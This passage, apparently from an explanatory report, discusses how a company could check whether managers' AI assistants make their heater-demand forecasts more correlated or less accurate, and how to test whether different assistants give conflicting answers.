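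This is only suggestive, because the managers may have influenced each other in the meeting. The company could separate the assistant's influence from the managers' influence on each other by asking for another forecast after they consult their assistants and before they meet. It could also count the managers who moved towards the assistant's forecast even though their own first forecast was closer to the truth.

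One winter provides far too little evidence to estimate how strongly two managers' errors are correlated. If the correlation is r = 0.25 over 12 forecasts, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.38 and 0.72. With 100 forecasts, the range is 0.06 to 0.43. The company would have to record forecasts for each product and region, as the ski-wear maker Sport Obermeyer did for 248 items, and add monthly forecasts that it can check sooner. Even then, the range would understate the uncertainty, because one mild winter affects every heater forecast.

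The mild winter also raises r whether or not anyone used an assistant. Since the same weather affects both the first and final forecasts, the company should look at how r changes between them. It should also check accuracy, because in the earlier model an assistant that mirrored its users' errors left r low but made the group's average worse.

Fragmentation needs a separate check. Every month or so, the colleague could have all nine managers put the same questions to their assistants, word for word, five times each in new chats. Some questions should have a known answer, such as how many heaters the company sold last winter. Any conflict among those answers points to a fault or to a difference in which files people may open. Other questions should require a judgment, such as a forecast of next winter's demand.

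Suppose the sales manager's five answers to the demand question range from 10,800 to 11,300, and the finance manager's range from 8,900 to 9,400. The gap between the managers is much larger than the variation within each one's answers, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the gap disappears when both turn off memory and personal instructions, those settings caused it. If it remains, the likely cause is that the assistants can open different documents. The colleague needs to see only the answers to these test questions, not the managers' private chats.

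If the final average is regularly less accurate than the first, the company can go back to the first forecasts and count the assistant once. If the assistants disagree about last winter's sales, the company should correct the files or clear the memories before anyone debates next winter's sales.

Managers who record their forecasts first may then ignore good advice from the assistant. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had committed themselves to an answer ignored most of the correct advice. This matters less if the company counts the assistant's figure separately. Managers might also secretly consult the assistant before sending their first forecast, especially if they expect their bosses to compare their forecasts.

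The evidence for separate judgments comes mainly from yes-or-no questions and from answers that researchers combined afterwards. The calculations of accuracy, spread and correlation are standard. No one has tested whether busy managers would keep to the procedure, whether recording their forecasts would change how they use the assistant, or whether differences on the monthly test questions would predict real misunderstandings between colleagues. A company could test the procedure by using it for a randomly chosen half of its products and comparing the forecasts for the two halves.
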